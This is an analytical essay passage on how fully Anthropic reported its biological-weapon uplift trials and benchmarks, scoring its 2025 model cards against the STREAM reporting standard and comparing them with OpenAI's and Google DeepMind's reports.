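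Contracts may contain prices or other commercial details, so Anthropic has an ordinary reason not to publish them in full. It could still disclose whether its specialists may publish their own findings and whether their pay depends on the results. It could also report how many graders there were without putting them at risk, as naming them might.

Anthropic more likely left out the number of graders and the definition of a symbol through haste or for brevity than for safety. Harmless facts about biology may become dangerous in combination, which is a serious concern, but it is hard to see how that could apply to these details. Anthropic has not claimed that they are dangerous.

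### Applying the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) soon offered a more detailed test of openness, with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations, and included staff from METR and from SecureBio, which has written tests for Anthropic. STREAM assesses only how clearly a developer describes a test, so a poor test could pass if the developer described it fully.

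The standard appeared in August 2025, three months after the Opus 4 card, so Anthropic could not have followed it. Its first version is meant for *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model, and McCaslin and colleagues warned that meeting it would not be enough for an uplift trial. Most of the criteria still make sense for uplift trials, because they also have tasks, graders and scores. The table applies the main criteria to the May trial. "Partly" means that Anthropic gave some of the information, which would not always earn partial credit under STREAM's stricter rules.

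| STREAM asks for | May 2025 card | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and ability being tested | Help for novices planning to acquire a weapon; limits of a written test | Yes |
| Results that would show danger or safety | Ratios of 5 and 2.8; nothing on whether Anthropic set them in advance | Partly |
| Example task and answer | None | No |
| How experts made and checked the rubric | Deloitte updated it | Partly |
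| Graders and their qualifications | Deloitte; no number or qualifications for this trial | Partly |
| Blinding and agreement between graders | None | No |
| Version of the model | Early version of Sonnet 4; version of Opus 4 unclear | Partly |
| Safeguards and tools | No safeguards; extended thinking and Research tools | Yes |
| Average performance | All three groups | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | ± without a definition | Partly |
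| Number, background and recruitment of participants | Range and recruiting firms; no education | Partly |
| Time, resources and incentives | Up to two days and basic internet; nothing on pay | Partly |
| Conclusion and weight of each test | Conclusion clear; weights missing | Partly |
| Time the company had to study the results | None | No |

Anthropic's disclosure was strongest on the danger and its own conclusion, and weakest on the grading. This weakness is significant because the uplift ratio depends entirely on the grades. McCaslin and colleagues cited the trial as an example of a test that could provide valuable information, but might be less useful if outsiders can't scrutinise its method.

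STREAM gives credit only for information in the document under review, so that readers don't have to assemble the evidence themselves. This rule is somewhat harsh on Anthropic, which had published the ratios of 2.8 and 5 in February, before it reported the Opus 4 result. That timing is good evidence that the company didn't choose the limits to suit the result, but a reader of the May card alone would miss it. The rule also protects against selective reporting, because that reader would need the earlier card to learn about the abandoned 80% criterion.

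The question about time matters because TIME reported a ten-day delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Anthropic's card did not mention. STREAM also asks developers to report important disagreements about the results. If Anthropic had done this, its official account might have included the staff's reported doubts.

McCaslin and colleagues gave provisional advice specific to uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. Pay can strongly affect how hard participants work, so a trial should try to match the motivation of a determined attacker. Testers should also report how they stopped people from breaking the rules. Someone in a control group could secretly use an ordinary chatbot at home, which would make Claude's contribution look smaller. Participants who know each other could share answers, which may have been a problem when Anthropic tested its own employees in February. Anthropic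 did not describe its precautions against either problem.

Many of the practitioners interviewed also thought that tasks done only on paper or a computer were very doubtful substitutes for a real attempt. Better reporting would not fix this problem, but Anthropic had acknowledged much the same limitation in its card.

When a detail is truly sensitive, STREAM allows the developer to leave it out, give it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Anthropic had already promised the US and UK institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report, so it could have asked one of them to confirm in a few sentences that the withheld results were consistent with its public conclusion. That would have made the secrecy much easier to accept without revealing any biological details.

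### How other developers compare

Anthropic was one of the more open developers in 2025, although the general standard was low. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because each was detailed by the standards of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little to compare.

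Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for the best-documented test in the Opus 4 card. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. These counts exclude uplift trials and expert red-teaming, so they don't cover Anthropic's most distinctive evidence. The scoring also required judgment, though the researchers discussed their disagreements and gave each company a chance to object.

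Anthropic earned its best result for a set of laboratory-knowledge questions that was already public, so the danger of disclosure is a poor explanation for most of the missing information about that test. This suggests that much of Anthropic's incomplete reporting had little to do with protecting secrets.

The three companies also left out different things. In reporting results on versions of SecureBio's virology test, only Google DeepMind labelled its confidence intervals, and only Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores for comparison. Each company could have improved its report by including the kind of information a rival already published. None included an example question from its benchmarks or stated specifically what results would have overturned its conclusions.

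Reed and colleagues used Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons to show why it matters to publish example questions. Anthropic described the general subject but not what the questions required a model to do, such as recall a fact or work out a plan. A score of 17 out of 33 means something different in each case. OpenAI had published a redacted example from one of its own tests, so a developer can show the form of a question without its dangerous content.

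The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 indicator is a cruder comparison. Of seven companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI), the institute credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. The indicator records only whether a company reported a trial and the main features of its design, so it doesn't show how well a trial was documented. The institute did not list OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, although OpenAI had described that trial, including its random assignment and blinded grading, more openly than Anthropic described the trial the institute credited.

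Since then, Anthropic has run more trials, including several with PhD scientists, and outside researchers have published large studies of novices working in a laboratory and on a computer. Readers now depend less on Anthropic for evidence about uplift, but they can't learn from the outside studies what Anthropic's own trials found or how it made its decisions.

SecureBio's separate reports on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5, also disclose more than Anthropic's summaries of Deloitte's work. SecureBio says it plans to keep publishing such reports when they would help with transparency.

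### Does the public evidence support the decisions?

Ho and Berg's objection to the unreachable ratio of 5, like the LessWrong post on AI companies' evaluation reports, is about how developers draw conclusions from results. An Anthropic employee replied that the ratio was one of many measures, but outsiders still cannot see how much weight the company gave each one.

The gaps in disclosure do little to weaken Anthropic's case on Opus 4, because the company claimed only that it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The published scores and the summary of Deloitte's concerns are enough to support that claim.

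Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, so it needed stronger evidence for this model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and details of a test are less likely to help an attacker if the model can't provide much help. Yet Anthropic disclosed about as much for Sonnet 4 as for Opus 4, and did not explain Sonnet 4's middling scores on the long virology tasks.

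The same argument applies less well to Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the CB-2 threshold but believed could help expert teams. Details about its strengths would be more dangerous to publish, so it would be better to give an independent assessor the full results than to make more detail public.

Anthropic could also publish its human specialists' objections to its account, as it did with Mythos 5's criticisms of the August 2026 Risk Report.
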